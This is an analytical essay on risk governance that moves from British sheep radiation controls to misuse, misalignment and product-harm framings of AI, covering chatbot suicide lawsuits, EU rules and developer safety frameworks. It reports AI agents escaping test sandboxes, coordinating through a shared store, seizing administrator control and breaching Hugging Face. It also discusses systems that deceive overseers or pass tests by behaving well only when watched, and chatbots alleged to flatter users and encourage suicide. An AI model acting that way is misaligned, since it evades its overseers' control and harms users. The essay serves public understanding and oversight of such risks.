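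Under Renn's division, experts estimate the deaths, so fear does not change the figures of 2 and 20. A concern assessment might show that people are mistaken about the chemical, in which case explaining the facts would be much cheaper than regulating it. It might also show that they object because the factory's owner never asked for their consent, which a lower death toll on the roads would not address. Sunstein accepts that fear can do real harm, such as when people stop eating safe food. He and Renn could still disagree about how many lives a government should give up for the sake of fairness or peace of mind. A government that chose to spend the money on the chemical should at least publish the figure of 18 deaths.

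The end of the British sheep controls shows how concern can affect a decision when the technical risk is very low. The Food Standards Agency arranged surveys of sheep in 2010 and 2011 and estimated that more highly exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year from the lamb, compared with a usual reference level of 1. At the standard conversion rate for caesium-137, an adult would have to eat about 77 kg of lamb at the 1,000-becquerel limit to receive 1 millisievert.

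At a workshop in 2010, farmers, officials and the meat industry still thought the most important factor in lifting the controls was how consumers perceived the health risk. Nisbet reports that stakeholders had long favoured monitoring every sheep, partly because it maintained confidence in the meat. The agency held a 12-week consultation, planned its communication with the industry and removed the controls in June 2012. It received no consumer complaints. Careful communication may have helped, but the fear of a consumer backlash may also have been exaggerated.

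### Studying people instead of giving them a say

Another worry is that an agency will study the public's concerns and then ignore them, or use the findings to manage opposition. Wynne has argued that institutions often assume a dispute is about risk, when people may be asking what a technology is for and who will control it. *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* (Wynne, 2008) is his reply to Darrin Durant's criticism of his work. Andy Stirling, who worked with Renn on the 2004 screen, has warned that officials can use participation, as well as expert analysis, to close down a debate and justify a decision they already favour.

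*Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) gives some support to this suspicion. It describes six approaches to participation, including a functionalist one that aims to collect all the knowledge needed to solve a problem and to avoid political paralysis by showing openness to all stakeholders. An agency could pursue the second aim without intending to change anything. Renn and Schweizer endorse the functionalist approach only in combination with deliberation, in which participants try to persuade each other with arguments.

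The best defence of concern assessment is that it was never meant to replace participation. Renn and Schweizer want the groups involved to help frame the problem, to have a fair chance to speak and to have a connection to the politicians who will act on the result, and a survey provides none of these. One of the six approaches treats participation as a way to discover people's preferences. Renn and Schweizer note that opinion polls are not enough under this approach, because people should first learn the likely consequences of each option.

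One useful question is whether the concern findings could still change the decision. If a council has already signed the contract for an incinerator, a new survey might improve the lorry routes, but it can't give residents a say in whether to build the plant. The sheep farmers had more influence in 1997, when radiation scientists asked them and other interested groups about alternatives to monitoring. These included clean feed, tests at markets and capsules of Prussian blue, a compound that stops sheep absorbing caesium. The groups rejected many of the options, and the existing scheme continued. Nisbet, who worked on this review, says that farmers also regained some dignity by helping to take measurements and discussing the results. They still deeply distrusted central government.

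### Separating facts from values

Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and law, rejects the idea that officials can deal with facts at one stage and values at another. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she described how American regulatory agencies and their scientific advisers negotiate the boundary between science and policy. If she is right, calling a political choice a scientific finding can protect it from challenge.

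Renn and Klinke reply that characterising a risk and evaluating it are separate tasks, but that different organisations need not do them. The same people can do both together, as American regulators tend to, provided they distinguish what the evidence supports from what they consider tolerable. European regulators more often give the two tasks to different bodies.

The sheep controls offer some support for this reply. The 1986 limit of 1,000 becquerels combined a measurement with a judgement about safety, so lamb seemed safe or dangerous depending on which side of the limit it fell. In 2011, the Food Standards Agency separated the estimated dose from the level it considered tolerable, so a critic could challenge one without challenging the other.

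The estimate still depended partly on value judgments. The agency had chosen to calculate the dose for more highly exposed consumers instead of average ones, and, as in the argument from inductive risk, it had to decide how much evidence was enough given how serious a mistake would be. But a critic who disagreed with the choice of consumers could ask the agency to repeat the calculation for a different group.

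## Three framings of AI risk: misuse, misalignment and product harm

People who worry about AI often disagree about what the risk is, whereas farmers, officials and scientists in the Cumbrian case agreed that it was radioactive caesium in lamb. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give his elderly father, the chatbot recommends far too much, and the father dies. An investigator concerned with misuse would ask whether the son wanted his father dead and bypassed the chatbot's safeguards. One concerned with misalignment would ask whether the system in some sense knew that the dose was lethal and recommended it anyway. One concerned with product harm would ask what tests the company ran before releasing the chatbot, and whether it warned people not to rely on the chatbot for doses.

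All three would read the same conversation, but they would look for different evidence and probably blame different people.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Product harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | A person who wants to do harm | A system with aims its developers did not intend | A defective, unsuitable or badly supervised product |
| Harms included | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, propaganda | Deception of overseers, sabotage, loss of human control | Self-harm, delusions, bad medical advice, missed diagnoses |
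| Harms left out | Accidents | Harm from a system that does what its developers intended | Disasters without precedent, and harm to society with no identifiable victim |
| Relevant evidence | Tests of dangerous capabilities, reports of attacks | Experiments on deception and oversight | Injuries, complaints, companies' internal documents |
| Responsible party | The attacker, and a developer who did too little to stop the attack | The developer | The company that designed or sold the product |

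### Google DeepMind's division

The AI company Google DeepMind uses two of these framings in its safety planning. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They have in mind a system at least as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They describe four areas of risk:

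- *Misuse:* a user instructs the system to do harm that the developer does not want, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment:* the system knowingly causes harm that the developer does not want, for instance by giving its overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
- *Mistakes:* the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
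- *Structural risks:* many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The areas differ in who, if anyone, has bad intentions, and the remedy depends on this. A developer can deal with hostile users by restricting what they can get from the system, but has to treat a hostile system more like an untrustworthy employee. Shah and colleagues stress that the areas overlap and don't cover everything.

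Their plan covers only misuse and misalignment, and only severe harm, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. They leave the exact threshold to society, but they exclude anything that already happens regularly, such as fatal car crashes. For most lesser risks, they think developers can release a technology in stages and fix problems as they appear. This approach would not work for harm so large that waiting to observe it first would be unacceptable.

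This selection rule is clear, and it excludes most of what the product harm framing is about. The plan does not cover a death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot, however good the evidence. Shah and colleagues say that other risks matter too, and they do not suggest that such deaths are unimportant.

They set mistakes aside because testing and other ordinary safety engineering have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI. This may be too optimistic, because thousands of copies of one AI model could make the same mistake on the same day, while human operators tend to make different mistakes at different times.

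The second *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, instead groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable products and loss of control over AI, so misalignment and much product harm fall into one category. Combining them has a practical advantage, because outsiders may find it very hard to establish whether a system "knew" that its answer was wrong.

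### The case for misuse

Governments and AI companies concerned with security tend to emphasise misuse. Google DeepMind's policy for its most advanced models includes tests for capabilities that would help an attacker, as do the policies of several competitors. Most of the misuse publicly known by 2025 was less dramatic, such as faked images of politicians and scam calls by impersonators. Shah and colleagues are more concerned about mass political manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

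They argue that laws, police forces and social norms now prevent most severe deliberate harm, and that AI could weaken this protection. It could give attackers expert knowledge and help them avoid detection. It could also replace accomplices, who might refuse to take part or might go to the police. Society also needs time to adapt its defences to any new technology.

A calculation shows why expert knowledge matters. Suppose 100 people in a country want to cause a disaster, and 1 person in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If skill and intention are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gives the skill to 1 person in 10, the expected number rises to 10, although nobody has become more malicious. This assumes that skill is the main obstacle. If attackers also need rare materials, the danger could rise much less.

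*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that developers can't make a model safe against misuse, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a fraudster targeting a company's employees might ask a model to summarise their public profiles and then write a persuasive email. An honest marketer could make the same requests, so a model that refused them to stop the fraudster would also refuse the marketer.

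Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed downstream of the model. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training already stop many fraudsters and would also stop some who use AI. For biological weapons, they would focus on the purchase and screening of materials. They point out that restrictions on AI can hurt defenders, who use it to find weaknesses in their own software, while determined attackers can train their own models.

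This argument is persuasive for fraud, because the email has to get past a filter and a reader. It is weaker for attacks that face no later checkpoint or a badly run one. The two sides disagree mainly about which defences to rely on, and both accept some of the other's approach. Shah and colleagues include stronger defences in society among their measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards in the model slow down casual attackers.

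Better evidence about attackers would help assess misuse risk, because capability tests show what somebody could do with a model but not whether anyone will try. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI, and that incident databases depend on what journalists happen to report.

### The case for misalignment

Many AI safety researchers consider misalignment the most serious risk, because a misaligned system could defeat attempts to correct it. Developers train a system partly by rewarding outputs that overseers judge to be good. Once the system is better at a task than its overseers, they may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Shah and colleagues compare this to a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. If overseers reward answers that only look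 good, they may train the system to deceive them. A system that behaves well in the situations its training covered may also behave badly in new ones.

Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help with oversight, for example by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In case this fails, they would also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does. To test these defences, researchers can train or instruct a model to behave badly and see how much it can do despite them.

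Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They use "speculative" to mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They consider nuclear war different because its probability reflects an open future that measurement could not reveal.

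They also expect companies to discover dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can investigate by examining a model's internal workings.

Early testing works only if misaligned systems fail the tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems conceal harmful aims, and 95% of the other 900 pass a safety test.

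| Share of concealing systems that pass | Concealing systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Concealing share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

The test is useful in the first row, where it reduces the share of harmful systems from 10% to 2.3%. In the second row, the systems recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so the company learns nothing from a pass. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. The disagreement is about whether detection will improve faster than deception.

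Early failures are not always harmless, either. During testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A supporter of Narayanan and Kapoor's view could fairly reply that people noticed the attack and stopped it, but it was still more serious than stealing paperclips.

Calling misalignment "speculative" is also a weaker reason to lower its priority than it might seem. Astronomers tracked the asteroid YR4 closely because they did not know whether it would hit the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more research on AI risks, but they oppose drastic restrictions based on a risk that may not exist.

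### The case for product harm

People who emphasise product harm include injured users and their families, consumer lawyers and a growing number of American state officials. Their best argument is that AI products are already harming people they can name. They can also draw on a century of experience in holding manufacturers responsible for harm caused by cars, medicines and machinery.

Some product failures involve no conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Nobody had bad intentions, and the software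 had no hidden aims. Better testing in real hospitals might have revealed the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor only partly share the consumer lawyers' view. They treat AI as a tool under human control and want regulators to focus on how people use it. They also see limits to liability, because the cause of a harm can be uncertain and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the largest risks are harms to society such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, few of which would give an individual grounds to sue a manufacturer.

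### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The parties had settled by January 2026, so no jury heard the case.

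Lawyers disagree about what the ruling established. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question of whether a chatbot is a product as still open. Both descriptions are understandable because, at this stage, a judge decides only whether a claim can go forward if the allegations are true. The question matters because American product liability law covers products, not services, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service.

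The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version to market to win the AI race. On this account, a business decision caused the death as much as anything the chatbot wrote.

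OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the court that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT brought up suicide six times as often as he did. Both figures could be correct, and neither shows what would have happened without the chatbot.

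It might not be possible to settle that question with statistics either. Suppose a company compared two versions of a chatbot, each with a million users, and found 50 suicides among users of one and 40 among users of the other. Chance could easily produce a difference of 10, since the standard error of the difference is about √90, or 9.5. A jury therefore has to rely heavily on the conversations, expert witnesses and the company's internal documents.

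Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI also cited "misuse" in its defence. In product law, misuse usually means using a product in a way that its maker neither intended nor could reasonably foresee, which is quite different from a criminal using AI to attack other people. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and confusing them would help a company by making an injured user sound like an attacker.

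In February 2026, a judge brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, including one by the Raines, who had opposed the move. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) calls them the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", whereas the lawyers who asked for coordination had called them the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". The order paused the cases until a new judge took over and did not address whether the claims were true. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and tendency to flatter users made people psychologically dependent on it.

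The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the lawyers' request concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A remedy that protected only children would not have covered the three adults. The product can also harm people who never used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) describes a separate case in which the heirs claim that conversations with ChatGPT led a man to kill his mother and himself.

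Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after a similar suit from Florida. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Renn's 2005 framework, which focused on physical harm, would have left out the last two. Four more private suits followed the same day, and the lawyers expect them to join the coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix report no verdict in any of the cases.

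### Product law in Europe

The European Union has already settled the question, raised in the United States, of whether software is a product or a service. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older products.

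An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her claim is probably right. It can also order the company to disclose evidence. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, but discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves.

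Making claims easier doesn't solve a more basic problem with liability: a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose a company with assets of £100 billion sells a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most £100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. The incentive would be even weaker if the disaster killed most of the potential claimants. Liability therefore suits the harms in the chatbot cases much better than those in DeepMind's plan.

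### Disagreements about goals and evidence

In Renn's account, people accept a selection rule only if they agree on the goal and on what present knowledge implies for it. The misuse and misalignment framings need not conflict on either point. Shah and colleagues include both because they want to prevent severe harm, whatever its origin. Some people with the same goal might still rank misuse first because attackers already exist, while others might rank misalignment first because society has less experience with it. This disagreement is about evidence, so research could narrow it.

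The division between severe harm and product harm is partly about goals. Each side wants to prevent something different, even if everybody involved would prefer to prevent both. As with the food additives, one can test this by asking what evidence would change each side's mind. The Raines would not drop their case if someone proved that AI could never escape human control, and a plan limited to threats to humanity would not cover deaths caused by chatbots even if there were proof of a hundred.

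But evidence matters here too, because people who want to save as many lives as possible still have to compare the risks. The lawyers in the ChatGPT cases cite OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If ChatGPT killed one user in a million each year, about 700 people would die annually. A disaster that would kill 10 million people carries the same expected deaths if its probability is about 0.007% a year. Someone who puts that probability at 1% would expect 100,000 deaths a year and give the disaster priority, while someone who puts it at zero would concentrate on the product.

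Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make this comparison responsibly, because there are no similar past events or precise models to estimate the probability from. Estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They have a good point about precision, but a government that sets its budget without a probability estimate is still judging which risk matters more.

They disagree with people who fear misalignment about both evidence and values. The disagreement about evidence is over whether tests and ordinary institutions will catch a dangerous system. On values, they believe a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Someone who gives enormous weight to preventing human extinction might accept restrictions on much weaker evidence.

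They also infer a lot from the history of electricity and computers, which took decades to change the economy. A critical reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still differ from those of earlier technologies. This seems logically right, because slow adoption gives institutions more time but doesn't show what they will have to deal with.

OpenAI and the Raines disagree mostly about evidence. Neither side thinks a chatbot should encourage suicide, but they dispute whether this one did and whether it made a difference. They may also disagree about how much a company owes a user who was already ill, and expert testimony can't settle that question.

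### What happens when researchers combine the lists

One way to avoid choosing a framing is to collect the risks that others have identified. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a project led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists 777 risks drawn from 43 published classifications. By 2025 the database had grown to more than 1,600 risks.

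They sort each risk by its cause, using three questions. The percentages are from the 2024 version, and some sets of them don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Question | Answers in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 51%, humans 34%, other or unclear 15% |
| Is the outcome intentional? | Unintentional 37%, intentional 35%, unclear 27% |
| When does the risk occur? | After deployment 65%, before 10%, unclear 24% |

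The three framings fit this scheme fairly well. Misuse is intentional and caused by humans. Misalignment is usually caused by AI and also intentional, because the researchers count an outcome as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal. Product harm is unintentional and may be caused by the AI system or by the people who designed or supervised it. The published percentages don't show how many risks have each combination of answers, but misuse can't exceed the share of human-caused risks, which are 34% of the total.

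A second classification covers the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Share of risks, 2024 | Share of documents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 14% | 68% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 46% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 59% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 5% | 24% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 37% |
| Competition between developers or states | 1% | 12% |

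These figures measure how often people wrote about a risk, not how often harm occurs. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI, appeared in only 24% of the documents but became a central issue in court soon afterwards. A regulator who set priorities from the lists in 2024 might have given it little attention.

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as the original document presented it, so they kept that document's framing. This is sensible for a catalogue, but combining many lists this way doesn't produce a neutral one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares several ways of dividing up the largest risks and calls their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". That seems right, though a subjective division can still be useful if people know its purpose. DeepMind's division, for example, was meant for choosing technical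 defences and would be of little use to a court.

### Can people hold all three?

Real cases often fit more than one framing. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. Bernard and Hendrix note that the state lawsuits cite "rogue" agents alongside injuries to consumers, and that Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents. A consumer protection suit can thus include behaviour that AI safety researchers would call misalignment.

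Flattery by chatbots is harder to classify. If OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT flatter its users to keep them talking, as the states allege, the system did what its developer intended, and any resulting harm is product harm. If the flattery was an unwanted effect of training, it may be misalignment, since Shah and colleagues count even an "instinctive" bias as a kind of knowledge. A user who believed the flattery would suffer the same harm in either case, but the classification depends on what people at OpenAI intended, which the two sides will argue about in court.

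The three framings are compatible as descriptions, but a remedy for one kind of harm can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that both misaligned and aligned AGI could lead to catastrophe. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this problem, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

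Whether there is a conflict depends on whose wishes the system follows. Shah and colleagues define misalignment by the developer's intent, so a system that refuses to help a terrorist is aligned. Under that definition, there is no conflict as long as refusals work, but it returns if users can easily get around them, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

Openness causes a similar problem. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets outside researchers study it and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. It also lets attackers remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy that turns out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can settle such questions. They cautiously favour openness for now, but want governments to be ready to change policy.

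Other measures make sense under every framing. Governments could protect whistleblowers, fund research into how people use and abuse AI, and require companies to report serious incidents. People don't have to agree on which risk matters most before collecting better evidence about all of them. They would still need to set priorities, because a safety team that spends a month testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons can't spend the same month studying emotional dependence.

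### Harms that all three miss

All three framings direct attention to a user, a system or a product that went wrong. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out some risks, such as AI's effects on the stability of nuclear deterrence. If each of two countries fears that the other's AI could locate its missiles, both might prepare to launch sooner, even if no one has misused AI and every system works as its designers intended.

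Systems can also cause harm through their interactions. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably contributed to this "flash crash", and regulators responded with new rules for pausing trading. Testing each trading program separately might not have revealed a problem.

Systems that never interact can together cause harm if they are too similar. Suppose ten employers use software that wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a suitable applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model and it always gives her the same result, the chance is 10%. Each employer would measure the same error rate in both cases, so no employer could tell from its own tests that all ten were rejecting the same people.

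Another gap in the three framings is concentrated power, partly because of how people define misuse. Shah and colleagues define it as use that goes against the developer's wishes, which would exclude a developer that used its own system to seize political power or a government that built a system for mass surveillance. A broader definition, covering anyone who deliberately uses AI to do harm, would include both, but not a company that gained enormous influence simply because most people preferred its product.

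If governments try to prevent misuse by allowing only a few trusted companies to build powerful AI, attackers may find it harder to obtain, but those companies become more powerful and everyone else more dependent on them. An assessor who had selected misuse as the risk would record the attackers' reduced access as a success and might have no reason to measure the companies' increased power or others' dependence on them.

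## How each framing changes the monitoring and screening of AI

After framing a risk, people still have to decide which warnings to watch for, how to sort cases and which measurements to rely on. An organisation worried about misuse might look for people who ask a chatbot how to break into a bank's computers. One worried about misalignment would look for a system that tries to break in without being asked, and one worried about product harm would spend more time reading customer complaints.

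| | Misuse | Misalignment | Product harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Suspicious requests, attempts to get around safeguards, reports of attacks | Unintended behaviour in training and tests | Complaints, injuries, lawsuits |
| Main sorting question | What could a hostile user do with the system? | Could the system act against its developer's wishes without being stopped? | What is the product for, and who uses it? |
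| Most relevant test | The system's full ability, with safeguards off | Its behaviour when cheating would pay, or when it seems unobserved | The finished product, with ordinary users |
| Who receives the case | Security teams, police | The developer's safety researchers, outside evaluators | Consumer regulators, courts |

The warning signs also appear at different times. A company can test a model's hacking ability before release, but complaints come only after people have used the product. However, complaints show what happens in real use, which a laboratory test may get wrong.

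### Two screens in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, first sorts AI by purpose. It treats many uses as high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component in a product, such as a lift, that already needs an independent safety check. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

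These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Sorting by purpose is quick because a company knows what its product is for before any harm occurs. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it has never made a mistake. But a use in a listed area can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the software only puts CVs into a standard format. The supplier makes this judgement first and has an interest in finding no significant risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that companies may game such definitions and that general-purpose systems do not fit easily into one category.

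Companionship isn't one of the list's eight areas, so a companion chatbot like those in the American lawsuits would not normally count as high-risk, however many complaints its maker received. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within those areas. Other rules could still apply, such as the Act's ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

The second screen applies to general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this figure is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion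 tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, though users might not notice any difference.

People can estimate computation, like the persistence of a chemical, before they know what harm will follow. It is a rough guide, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A developer can argue that its large model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. However, the threshold covers only training, and a model may become more dangerous if its users let it work on a problem for much longer.

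Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It names four risks that they must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

The first three are mainly about misuse, and the last is close to misalignment. Information about product harm comes mostly from incident reports. The Code calls for a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days if the model's involvement may have led to a death.

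The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for failures such as poor safeguards is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

### The risks that developers track

The leading AI companies also have their own screens, usually called safety frameworks. A framework lists a few dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level of one. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covers similar capabilities and adds harmful manipulation and, more tentatively, a model's ability to undermine human control. Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, includes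 chemical and biological weapons, automated research and the risk that the company's own models might sabotage important work.

The three companies agree that weapons and automated research matter, but they disagree about manipulation. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and said it would address it through other policies, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Evidence that a chatbot could change people's political views might therefore count towards a formal threshold at Google DeepMind but fall under the usage rules at OpenAI.

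None of these frameworks sets a threshold for emotional dependence or delusions. The companies can still test for such harms separately. OpenAI, for example, said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. But a chatbot could do badly on such a test without reaching any of the framework's thresholds.

### Disputed conventions

Older industries often express their limit on acceptable risk as a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable.

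AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. This is easier to test than the probability of an attack, but it leaves out attackers' intentions, materials and access to the model. Ziosi and colleagues think this makes safeguards harder to justify, because nobody has tied the safeguards to a particular chain of events. They add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that a performance test can't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

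Developers also disagree about the baseline. Many assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. They may compare the model with a human expert, the company's previous model or a competitor's latest one. Suppose each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, and the company accepts an increase of that size. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1¹⁰), even though every model passed. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would reveal the increase.

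A third problem is deciding which uses to test. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also point out that the usual division between developer, supplier and user is often unclear for general-purpose AI. OpenAI had all three roles when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

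The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the improvised message board, but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

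The store failed under the load on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Two of Renn's indicators fit these events well. The first note was an unusual event, and internet access from a supposedly closed sandbox was a gap between what engineers expected and what they observed. His complaint about poor communication fits even better, since some staff knew about the message board in late May and in June, but OpenAI says its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders handling the July response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*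 (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. Its report doesn't give the number of equally strange training events that were false alarms, so it's hard to judge how seriously staff should have taken a single note in May. The handling of the 27 June alarm is harder to excuse, because people had already investigated it and found agents using the store to communicate and move through the network.

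### The search for a culprit

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a security incident, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, after an alarm about separate activity on its internal network.

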